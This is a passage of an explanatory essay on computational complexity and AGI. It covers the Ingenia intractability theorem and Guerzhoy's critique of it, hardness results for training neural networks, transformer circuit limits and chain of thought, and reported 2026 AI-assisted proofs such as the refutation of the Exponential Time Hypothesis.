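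Translation, question answering and programming, by contrast, did not require separate machines. A developer trains one model to predict text of every kind, including bilingual pages, textbooks and source code, then trains it further on feedback, and it gets better at all three. This fits Chow's looser criterion, which is whether the methods for one problem carry over to the rest. The methods carried over a long way but not completely, since METR's researchers found none of the models' evaluations useful.

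People also carry out a literal version of Yampolskiy's conversion every day, for example when they type "Translate this contract into English" into a chatbot and paste in a contract written in Finnish. This conversion is of the useful kind because it takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of Finnish. The quality of the answer depends on the subject, as OpenAI's figures of 79% and 25% show.

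The parallel improvement doesn't show that solving one of these tasks leads to solving the others. A common cause explains it just as well, because all three draw on knowledge that people have written down, and the same training supplies it. The specialised translators of 2018 are a better test of whether solving one task helps solve another. Their builders had come close to professional quality on single sentences without getting any nearer to a program that writes software. The last part of translation, where the meaning depends on the whole document and on what the writer was trying to do, seems to have needed a more general system. Raymond's Jargon File entry and Shapiro said roughly the same about language.

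### Has AGI arrived?

Groppe and Jain define an AI-complete problem as one on which a machine needs AGI to reach human-level performance. If machines now match people at such problems, either AGI has arrived or the problems never required it.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) choose the first answer in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection or a humanlike way of thinking. No individual person can do everything that people can do, yet we call people generally intelligent. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and they argue that we should judge machines the same way. A system that converses like a person, solves hard mathematical problems and writes working software would then qualify, despite its strange mistakes.

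*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), states the second answer most carefully. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and draws its list of abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. Ten abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and vision, count for 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 did very well on reading, writing and mathematics but scored zero on storing new long-term memories. By this measure, a machine could translate, pass exams and write code and still lack much of what an educated adult can do.

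The equal weights are arbitrary, and GPT-5 is well behind the models of late 2026, so the 57% matters less than the profile of scores. Someone with severe amnesia can still be highly intelligent, and Chen and colleagues could fairly say the same of a chatbot, but such a person couldn't learn a new job. AGI in the usual sense must be able to learn new tasks, so a chatbot's lack of lasting memory counts heavily against calling it AGI.

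Tests on real work suggest that models still don't meet this stricter standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its own employees, not even the two in the title, which led Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Together with METR's finding on judgement and OpenAI's failure rates, this makes the second answer the better one for now. The five-minute Turing test, the picture CAPTCHAs and the science exams didn't require AGI.

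A defender can reply, as Groppe and Jain did, that machines solved only restricted versions and that the full tasks remain AI-complete. This reply is somewhat convincing for question answering and programming, since a machine that did either in full would be hard to distinguish from AGI. It is less convincing for driving, and barely convincing for CAPTCHAs. It also becomes weaker each time someone uses it after a machine has succeeded. Yampolskiy's 2012 proof doesn't specify how long the judge may talk to the machine, or whether the machine may answer that it doesn't know. A defender who wants the claim to be testable has to specify such conditions before the next machine is tested.

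## Has learning human-level intelligence been proved intractable?

The systems that did best on the old AI-complete tasks learned from examples of what people write and do. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that this method can't produce human-level intelligence in any realistic amount of time. Van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, and that a program with human-like behaviour exists and may run quickly. They deny only that anyone could find the program by learning from data in a feasible amount of time. Kalai had suggested to Aaronson that such a program might exist and be too hard to find. Van Rooij and colleagues say they have a theorem to that effect.

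### An engineer with perfect data

The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can repeatedly draw examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias, whereas real developers rely heavily on text scraped from the internet. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real developers.

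They call the task AI-by-Learning and define it with these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | the distribution from which Ingenia draws pairs of situations and behaviours |
| n | the number of bits that describe a situation |
| B | the set of all possible behaviours |
| Bₛ | the behaviours that a person might show in situation s |
| A | the program that Ingenia finds |
| K | the greatest length that A may have |
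| δ(n) | the required probability that the learning succeeds |
| ε(n) | the margin by which A must beat random guessing |

Given K and a way to draw examples from D, the task is to find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that, in a situation drawn from D, the program does something a person might do. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If there are eight possible behaviours and a person might show two of them, a random guess is right 25% of the time.

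The margins δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning that for large n they are at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If both are 1/n² and situations are 1,000 bits long, Ingenia succeeds if one training run in a million yields a program that beats guessing by one part in a million. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose this extremely low standard for human-like AI because a proof that even this is intractable would be stronger.

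### Telling a hidden rule from noise

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to human behaviour. An instance consists of a number k and a way to draw pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. In the first, some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y correctly from x. In the second, no program of length at most k, however slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss.

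The second case allows a program to beat 50% by at most 1/2 to the power n¹⁻ᶜ, where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If n is 1,000 and c is 1/2, that is about one part in three billion.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart, even though they are very different. Suppose a cipher with a secret key turns x into y. Anyone with the key can predict y perfectly, but the bits look like coin tosses to everyone else. Drawing more examples doesn't help much if finding the key would take longer than the age of the universe. Van Rooij and colleagues take the result that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable from a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara.

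They then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. The new method treats each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and sets K equal to k. It runs the learning method to get a program, then tests that program on fresh examples. It repeats this many times and keeps the program with the best score. If that program clearly beats 50%, the new method answers that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does.

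Suppose that in the first case each run has a 1% chance of finding a program that is right 51% of the time. A thousand runs would then all fail only about once in 23,000 attempts, and 250,000 fresh examples per program are enough to tell 51% from 50% reliably. In the second case there is no such program to find. The whole procedure takes polynomial time if the learning method does. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is too, a result they call the Ingenia theorem.

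"Intractable" here depends on an unproved assumption. Hirahara's result is about NP-hardness, and the procedure above uses random examples, so the assumption has to cover programs that make random choices. The assumption is NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of yes/no problems that such programs can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this assumption, which implies that P and NP differ. The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that SAT takes exponential time, does not disprove it.

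The limit on the program's length also matters more than it seems to. In the second case, the promise rules out only programs of length up to k. A learner that could return a longer program might do well even in that case, so its success would no longer show which case holds. Real developers don't insist on the shortest program that works, and often train networks much larger than necessary. A longer program probably wouldn't always help, since a good cipher resists programs of any practical size. But that argument relies on the separate assumption that secure ciphers exist, not on Hirahara's result.

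### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They argue that developers could finish a system in that time only by using a fast learning procedure or by cutting a slow one short, and that neither can solve an intractable problem. They therefore consider such systems at best "decoys" that only look like minds.

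On this view, impressive chatbots are not evidence against the theorem. They seem human-like because people test them casually, and because the field treats any improvement on last year's score as a good score. Stricter tests then show that the chatbots behave quite differently from people. Van Rooij and colleagues expect this cycle of claims and debunking to continue for as long as researchers ignore the theorem, however much the systems improve.

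They extend the argument to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because people can use each of these in an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because quickly building the parts and quickly combining them would be a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

The problem with this explanation is that the theorem's standard is so low. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even that standard and are "wrong in exponentially many situations". But the second failure doesn't imply the first. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible situations of 1,000 bits. If all were equally common, a program that was right in 99.9% of them would be wrong in about 10²⁹⁸ and still easily meet the standard.

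Chatbots also appear to do better than random guessing, at least in ordinary conversation. Almost no 300-character strings are messages a person might type, so guessing would hardly ever produce one. GPT-4.5 produced such messages reliably enough to pass Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing test.

Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that five minutes of small talk is a simple situation. They allow that the problem may be solvable for small n, and the theorem is about what happens as n grows. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it weakens the prediction, because an NP-hardness result doesn't specify the length at which a problem becomes unmanageable. That length could be a hundred characters or a hundred million, so the theorem doesn't show what developers will manage in the next few decades.

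### Two distributions with one name

Guerzhoy (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, since published in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal where the theorem appeared. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce AI-by-Learning, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a program can draw examples in polynomial time.

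The reduction works only with the second meaning. It gives the learning method whatever examples the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies, and these may come from a cipher. A method that learned human behaviour very well might learn nothing from them, and so could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. To get a contradiction, van Rooij and colleagues have to assume a method that learns from every such distribution. Guerzhoy points out that their appendix makes this assumption by requiring the method to work "regardless of the distribution".

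Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that programs have learned to classify well since 2012. Nothing in the proof depends on the examples being human behaviour, so the same steps would show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. Because a defender might object that ImageNet is finite or that the programs still make mistakes, he adds the simpler task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. That is easy for images of any size, but the proof would imply that it is intractable too.

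The mistake resembles calling one particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, and some formulas have a structure that makes them easy. If every condition joins only two variables, as in "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)", a program can decide in polynomial time whether some choice of values makes the formula true. Similarly, the Ingenia theorem means that no fast method learns every distribution that has a short rule behind it, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions.

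This also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier by supplying perfect data and a low pass mark. But they also made it harder, because Ingenia's method has to work for any behaviour, including ciphers, whereas a real developer's method only has to work for human behaviour.

### What a repair would need

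Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to repairing the proof, though he doesn't claim that it is beyond repair. The first is that somebody would have to define "human-like" mathematically. A reduction to the problem of learning human behaviour has to turn each instance of a hard problem into examples of human behaviour, and nobody can prove that it does so without an exact description of that behaviour. Yampolskiy's definition of AI-completeness also lacks such a description.

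Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour, though varied, is highly structured, so one can't avoid the definition by treating behaviour as practically arbitrary. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write English mostly write grammatical sentences. The requirement that a program can draw the examples quickly doesn't capture any of this structure, because it also allows distributions full of strings that no person would ever produce.

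The second obstacle is finding hard cases within human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that people with pen and paper can compute anything computable. The data might then include people working through arbitrary algorithms, including ciphers, whose results a learner would have to predict. Guerzhoy answers that it is far from obvious that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If the data include what they write on paper, the intermediate steps may make the algorithm much easier to learn. Most algorithms that people do carry out also exist as published code, which could be in the data.

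If the data leave out the intermediate steps, the task can become impossible for an uninteresting reason. Guerzhoy's example is the one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message. No learner can predict the encrypted message without the key, but neither can any person, and we don't consider people less intelligent for that. Anyone who repairs the proof using such a subset has to show that learning it matters for human-level intelligence.

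The third obstacle is inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. No method is better than another when averaged over every conceivable problem, but people only need methods that work on the problems they have. Image-recognition networks, for example, learn well from photographs because their design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. A suitable bias for human behaviour might exist, though Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find it. A proof of intractability would have to show that no such bias can help.

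Learning human-level intelligence can't be proved intractable for a single fixed distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program A behaves like people. A learning method that ignores its examples and prints A would be fast and solve the problem perfectly, although nobody knows how to write it down. Similarly, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" correctly answers whether P equals NP, but nobody knows which. An intractability theorem therefore has to cover a large family of distributions, so that no method can have every answer built in.

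A more promising version, which would at least be about minds, might ask for a method that could learn any possible person or culture from examples. But human languages and cultures probably vary much less than ciphers do, and someone would have to prove that learning them is hard.

### Brains, children and evolution

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the existence of human brains doesn't refute the claim that human-level intelligence is intractable. Brains show that human-like behaviour is possible, and perhaps that a fast program for it exists, but not that an engineer can find that program. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

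The answer is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't account for how children learn. A child takes in examples of human behaviour for some years and ends up behaving like a human. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child's brain carries out a learning method that works on real human behaviour with modest amounts of data and time. Ingenia is allowed any possible method, so this one should be available.

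One reply is that children start with brains shaped by evolution, which may have done the hard part of the learning. Guerzhoy (2026) responds in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable assuming P and NP differ, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Perhaps it did, since nobody would exist to ask the question on planets where it didn't. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ.

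The conjecture that P and NP differ concerns whole families of problems, and producing minds on Earth may not be one of the hard cases. If it isn't, the general hardness of learning doesn't show that minds are hard to produce, even if P and NP differ. Evolution's success is still weak evidence about what a company can do in a decade, because evolution had about four billion years and a whole planet to work with.

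### What is left of the theorem

Guerzhoy's critique reports a possible defence. The 2024 paper, and van Rooij on social media, suggest it is significant that the proof uses only distributions from which a program can draw examples in polynomial time, rather than completely arbitrary ones. This matters mathematically because it means the hardness doesn't come from bizarre data that no physical process could generate. But it doesn't answer Guerzhoy, since a cipher also produces its output in polynomial time.

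In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) tell psychologists that the 2024 work showed that creating human-level AI through machine learning is intractable, and that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI. They again call existing systems decoys and warn against using them in place of human participants in experiments. They treat the theorem as established and don't discuss the objection about D.

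The theorem holds as a result about learning in general, given the assumption about NP and BPP. Guerzhoy describes it as a proof that some distributions are not learnable even though programs can quickly draw examples from them, which researchers have roughly known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning. It refutes the belief that a good enough learning method could learn any rule from enough data. It doesn't show that learning to behave like a person is intractable, so the 2024 paper's main claim remains unproved.

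Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger argument against the word "inevitable", and it doesn't depend on a theorem. They argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a feasible procedure that is certain to find it, and nobody has shown that they have one. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

The same is true of part of their advice to psychologists. They warn that a system that behaves like a person may work differently inside, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Van Rooij and Guest add that people used tide tables to make predictions long before anyone could explain the tides. A chatbot that predicted human behaviour perfectly might therefore explain none of it, whether or not it was hard to build.

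### Impossible for another reason

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith also argue that AGI can't be built, but they don't rely on complexity theory. They write that their argument has nothing to do with computing speed or hardware, and claim that the mathematical models a computer would need can't be obtained. This is because human beings, in their view, are complex systems that constantly exchange energy and information with changing surroundings, and mathematics can describe such systems only partially.

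Their formal argument uses ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. If each player starts with $100, the average over all players grows by 5% a round and reaches about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, loses about 5% a round overall, and ends up with roughly 52 cents.

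Machine learning's guarantees hold only if the situations a system meets later follow the same distribution as its training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life isn't ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and nobody can sample it adequately. Van Rooij and colleagues, by contrast, grant a fixed distribution in the Ingenia thought experiment, where the engineer draws perfect examples from it, and argue that learning it still takes too long.

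"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" accepts that the brain is a physical system and that a computer could simulate it given the right equations and starting conditions. It objects that nobody could obtain these for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a good reply to people who infer from physics alone that AGI is achievable. But an AGI only has to do as well as people at intellectual tasks, and it could work quite differently from a brain.

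Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences of words absent from their training material. Shieber's estimate of how much a memory could hold implies that most conversations lasting several minutes must be new in this sense, yet chatbots handle them well. Landgrebe and Smith presumably have a deeper kind of novelty in mind, but they don't say how to recognise it.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that learning will fail, either. People learn from the past in the same changing world, without any guarantee, and usually cope. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to such processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. If a brain can do this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, Landgrebe and Smith need a further argument to show that a machine can't.

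## Is a lack of complexity research what holds AGI back?

Landgrebe and Smith think computational hardness has nothing to do with why AGI is out of reach. Šekrst, by contrast, concludes in her 2020 chapter that people who define AI and AGI have paid too little attention to computational complexity, and that "it seems to be the only limiting factor" on the way to AGI.

"It" could mean complexity itself, in which case some computation that AGI needs is too hard, or the lack of attention to complexity, in which case AGI would arrive sooner if more people studied complexity. Her sentence opens with a proof that training a tiny neural network is NP-complete, which suggests the first reading. But she spends much of the chapter explaining how people train large networks anyway, which fits the second reading better. The first claim needs evidence that AGI requires a computation that is too hard,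 and the second needs evidence that theorems about complexity help people build better machines.

### Training a network of three nodes

A neural network consists of units called nodes. In the networks behind these hardness proofs, each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training is the search for weights and thresholds that give the right outputs on a list of examples. In 1988 Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given network has any weights and thresholds that get every example on a given list right. The problem stays NP-hard even if the network has to get only two thirds of the examples right.

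Judd's question takes the network as part of the input, so the hard instances might all involve wiring that no engineer would choose. But Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in a 1992 paper that the problem is also hard for a very simple network with n inputs and three nodes. Two of the nodes read the inputs, each making one straight cut through the space of possible inputs, and the third combines their outputs into an answer. If a single cut can separate the yes examples from the no examples, a program can find it quickly, but deciding whether two suitable cuts exist is NP-complete.

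People nevertheless train networks with billions of weights. Part of the explanation is that Blum and Rivest's network is hard to train because it is small. Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples with yes/no inputs and may use as many nodes as she likes. She can give each yes example its own node, with weights that make the node respond only to that exact input, and have the last node answer yes whenever any of them responds. The network then gets every example right, and she never has to search for weights. It has only memorised its examples, like Block's conversation machine, and would be useless on new ones, but it shows that the difficulty lies in fitting the examples with a small, fixed number of nodes. Blum and Rivest also described a network that is hard to train but becomes easy to train with a more powerful representation.

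Šekrst lists larger networks among the usual remedies. Another is to replace the threshold with a smoother response. When a node jumps from 0 to 1, a slight change in a weight usually doesn't affect its output, so small changes don't show how to reduce the error. A smooth node's output changes slightly, so a program can repeatedly adjust every weight in the direction that reduces the error. This method, gradient descent, often ends at weights that are better than nearby ones but not the best possible. That is good enough for developers because they care about new examples, and they often keep the network from fitting the training examples too closely.

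Judd's two-thirds result shows that lowering the standard isn't always enough, but it is a worst-case result, and developers don't train on worst-case examples. Photographs and sentences have regularities that a network can learn, as Guerzhoy pointed out about human behaviour in general. If P and NP differ, these theorems rule out only a fast method that trains every network on every list of examples. Developers have found several fast methods for the examples people actually have.

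### Hard for people too

Computational hardness could still block AGI if people had some way around it that machines lack. The travelling-salesman experiments don't show that they do, because the volunteers' routes were good but not provably the shortest, and programs do better on much larger puzzles. Gwern reports in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that programs have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the best possible length.

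Aaronson sees no reason to believe that people can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Factoring is in NP, so people who could do this could also factor enormous numbers, and nobody can. He stresses that when theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that it seems at least as hard for humans as for computers.

Aaronson allows that people may be better at particular instances. For example, given a formula stating that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with no two sharing, a person sees at once that this is impossible. The SAT solvers he describes try one arrangement after another, and theorists have proved that large classes of such algorithms need exponentially many steps to rule it out. A program that counts could spot this pattern, though, and Aaronson adds that anyone who bases a claim of human advantage on such patterns has to explain why no polynomial-time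 program could ever spot them.

Gwern's essay answers Ramez Naam and others who expect computational hardness to keep AI's effects small. The theorems they rely on mostly concern exact, general methods and the worst case. An engineer can accept an approximate answer, use random choices, write a program for one kind of input, or change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot can always track its position. Gwern also quotes Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, who wrote that people working on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". Gwern replies that chess and Go are also hard in this sense and machines have mastered both, so computational hardness doesn't reserve a problem for people.

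### What P = NP would change

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson writes that if P ≠ NP, this limits all ordinary computers and plausibly brains too. To defeat humanity, he says, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones we got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

A practical fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would help with learning. A developer could use it to find the shortest fast program that fits a set of examples, because a computer can quickly check whether a candidate fits. Short rules that fit a lot of data tend to hold for new data, so this would be a powerful way to learn. It would also remove the obstacle that the Ingenia theorem describes. But the developer would still have to collect the examples, and the algorithm wouldn't help directly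 with a task like "Design an evaluation that METR could use", since no program can check the answer.

Machines can also outperform people without P = NP. Chess programs beat the best human players, yet even P = NP wouldn't give a fast way to play perfectly on boards of every size. A forced win for White has to work against every sequence of replies by Black, and there may be no short proof that it does.

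In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says that AI and other advances have brought us to "Optiland", where we get most of the good consequences of P = NP while encryption stays unbroken. That combination is surprising because a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would break most encryption. The likely explanation is that learning methods exploit regularities in data, and a good cipher has none that they can find. Encryption may not stay unbroken, however. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), Aaronson wrote in November that he was virtually certain AI laboratories had results that would break some encryption in use, though he didn't know which.

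### Where the progress came from

If neglect of complexity theory were the main thing holding AI back, one would expect progress to come from complexity theory. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders have typically estimated. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 5 × 10²³ three years later.

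This gives Šekrst little support, even though complexity theorists also care about better algorithms. "Algorithmic progress" here mostly means better network designs, data and training recipes, which developers find by trial and error. Kaplan's remark that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research makes sense if the research consists largely of experiments. A sixfold gain is also a constant factor, which complexity theorists deliberately ignore.

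The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has a similar history. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 while trying to improve machine translation, and judged it by the quality of its translations and how quickly it trained.

### Why it helps a model to write things down

Complexity theory is arguably most useful for explaining what transformers can and can't do. A transformer reads a text and produces the next word, or piece of a word, in one pass through a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. In each layer, every position in the text can take in information from all the earlier positions at once. The network can therefore do many computations in parallel but only a few in sequence.

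In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a circuit of fixed depth, built from gates that count their inputs, can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. Their proof assumes that the number of digits in the transformer's internal numbers grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that circuits of this kind can't solve some quite simple problems.

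One of these is a fairground game. A ball is under one of five cups, and the task is to work out where it ends up after a list of swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5, then cups 1 and 2". If the theorists are right, no transformer can answer in a single pass for lists of every length, although a child can do it by following the ball.

The model can track the ball if it is allowed to write. After each swap it notes where the ball is, and on the next pass it reads the note and handles one more swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in a second paper that the gain depends on how much the model may write. If the number of notes grows like the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. One note per swap is enough to solve the cup problem. If the number of notes can grow like any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

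Their 2025 work showed that filler text, such as a long row of dots, gives the network more room to work in parallel, but the network can still solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. The notes must contain intermediate results to get past that limit. They also showed that a network could solve problems like the cups without notes if its number of layers grew with the logarithm of the input's length. It could do this by repeatedly merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, which would take about ten rounds for a thousand swaps and about twenty for a million. Large models have dozens of layers, so the limit on a single pass may not matter for any list that a person would type.

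These theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, which leaves open whether training finds them. Google researchers reported in early 2022 that models did better on arithmetic and common-sense questions when prompted with worked-out reasoning, which they called a chain of thought. Here too, the proofs came later. Complexity theory is worth studying because it has explained one of the most useful discoveries about language models, but it didn't lead anyone to that discovery, so this case doesn't suggest that neglecting the theory held the field back.

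### AI refutes a hypothesis about SAT

In late 2026, AI systems began to help complexity theory in turn by settling several of its questions. The first to make headlines was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed about 25 years ago. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every choice of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, and better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ. The hypothesis was that the base can never get arbitrarily close to 1, so some fixed exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

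OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The proof gives an algorithm that counts how many choices of values satisfy the formula. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so for every base c above 1, the algorithm takes fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough.

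The new algorithm is faster only on very large problems. If we take Aaronson's rough formula literally, with natural logarithms, it overtakes the 1.31ⁿ methods at around a million variables, where either would need a number of steps with more than 100,000 digits. It would beat a method that took 1.01ⁿ steps only once the number of variables had more than 4,000 digits.

For AI, this changes little for now. Training a three-node network is still NP-complete, since that result doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithm also doesn't automatically speed up the problems that people convert into SAT, because conversions preserve polynomial running times but can lose smaller gains like this one. For example, if a conversion turns n yes/no choices into a formula with n² variables, the algorithm needs far more steps than trying all 2ⁿ choices.

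Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, and those problems may now turn out to be easier. Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis, told The Standard in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the result could make computing much more efficient in many settings. Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field. He would have preferred the result to come from a human who could explain how they thought of it.

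### Determinants and permanents

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine the same products, one for each way of picking exactly one entry from each row and each column, but the permanent adds them all while the determinant subtracts some. A table with 30 rows and 30 columns has about 2.7 × 10³² such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant of that table in roughly 9,000 multiplications, but nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

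VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that can be evaluated with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. VNP is a larger class, and Valiant proved that the permanent is complete for it, so if a polynomial number of operations were enough for the permanent, it would be enough for everything else in VNP. The new proofs show that it is not enough for the permanent. A list of OpenAI results from August, three months earlier, reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, includes a proof that formulas for the permanent need at least on the order of n⁴/log n operations. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua told Globes, in *Approaching super-intelligence*, that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools that Claude chose.

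The theorem is not an obstacle to AGI, because people can't compute large permanents either, and holding a conversation doesn't require computing them. The theorem also covers only procedures made of additions and multiplications, while a computer can manipulate a number's individual digits in other ways.

OpenAI's other results that autumn are closer to practical AI work. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a proof that the best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n²·²⁵ steps, compared with n³ for the method taught in school. Such multiplications take up most of a neural network's computing time. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the new method would take a billion steps instead of a trillion if the constant factors were equal, which they probably aren't.

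Ordinary multiplication shows how much the constants can matter. Šekrst says that Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured in 1960 that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires about n² steps, and that Anatoly Karatsuba disproved this within a week with a method that takes about n¹·⁵⁸⁵. Programs still use Karatsuba's method. A 2019 method that takes about n log n steps is faster only for numbers with more than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ digits, which is more than the universe could store.

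Good approximate answers, which Šekrst argues are enough, can also be hard to find in the worst case. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that specialists, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, have studied the proof closely. One known consequence involves choosing as few party guests as possible so that every pair of friends includes at least one chosen guest. If P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee a result noticeably better than twice the minimum. Real parties are usually much easier cases.

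### What these results did to forecasts

Two philosophers, Dean and Naibo (2024), had used complexity to predict that such results would remain difficult for machines. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* treats finding proofs as a decision problem, that of determining whether a statement follows from the accepted axioms. No algorithm can do this for every statement, so they argued that settling open questions would stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for people. They described the successes they examined as brute-force searches for an object that a program could check, such as a particular arrangement of numbers.

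The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis isn't of that kind, because it concerns how an algorithm behaves on formulas of every length. Dean and Naibo also gave the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of an open question. In November 2026, according to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had produced with Claude, with about 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The theorem that Dean and Naibo relied on still holds, since any given method will always fail on some statements. Their forecast failed because the theorem is about all statements, and mathematicians work on the few that interest them. People made the same mistake about real networks when they reasoned from the hardness of training every possible network.

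### P versus NP remains open

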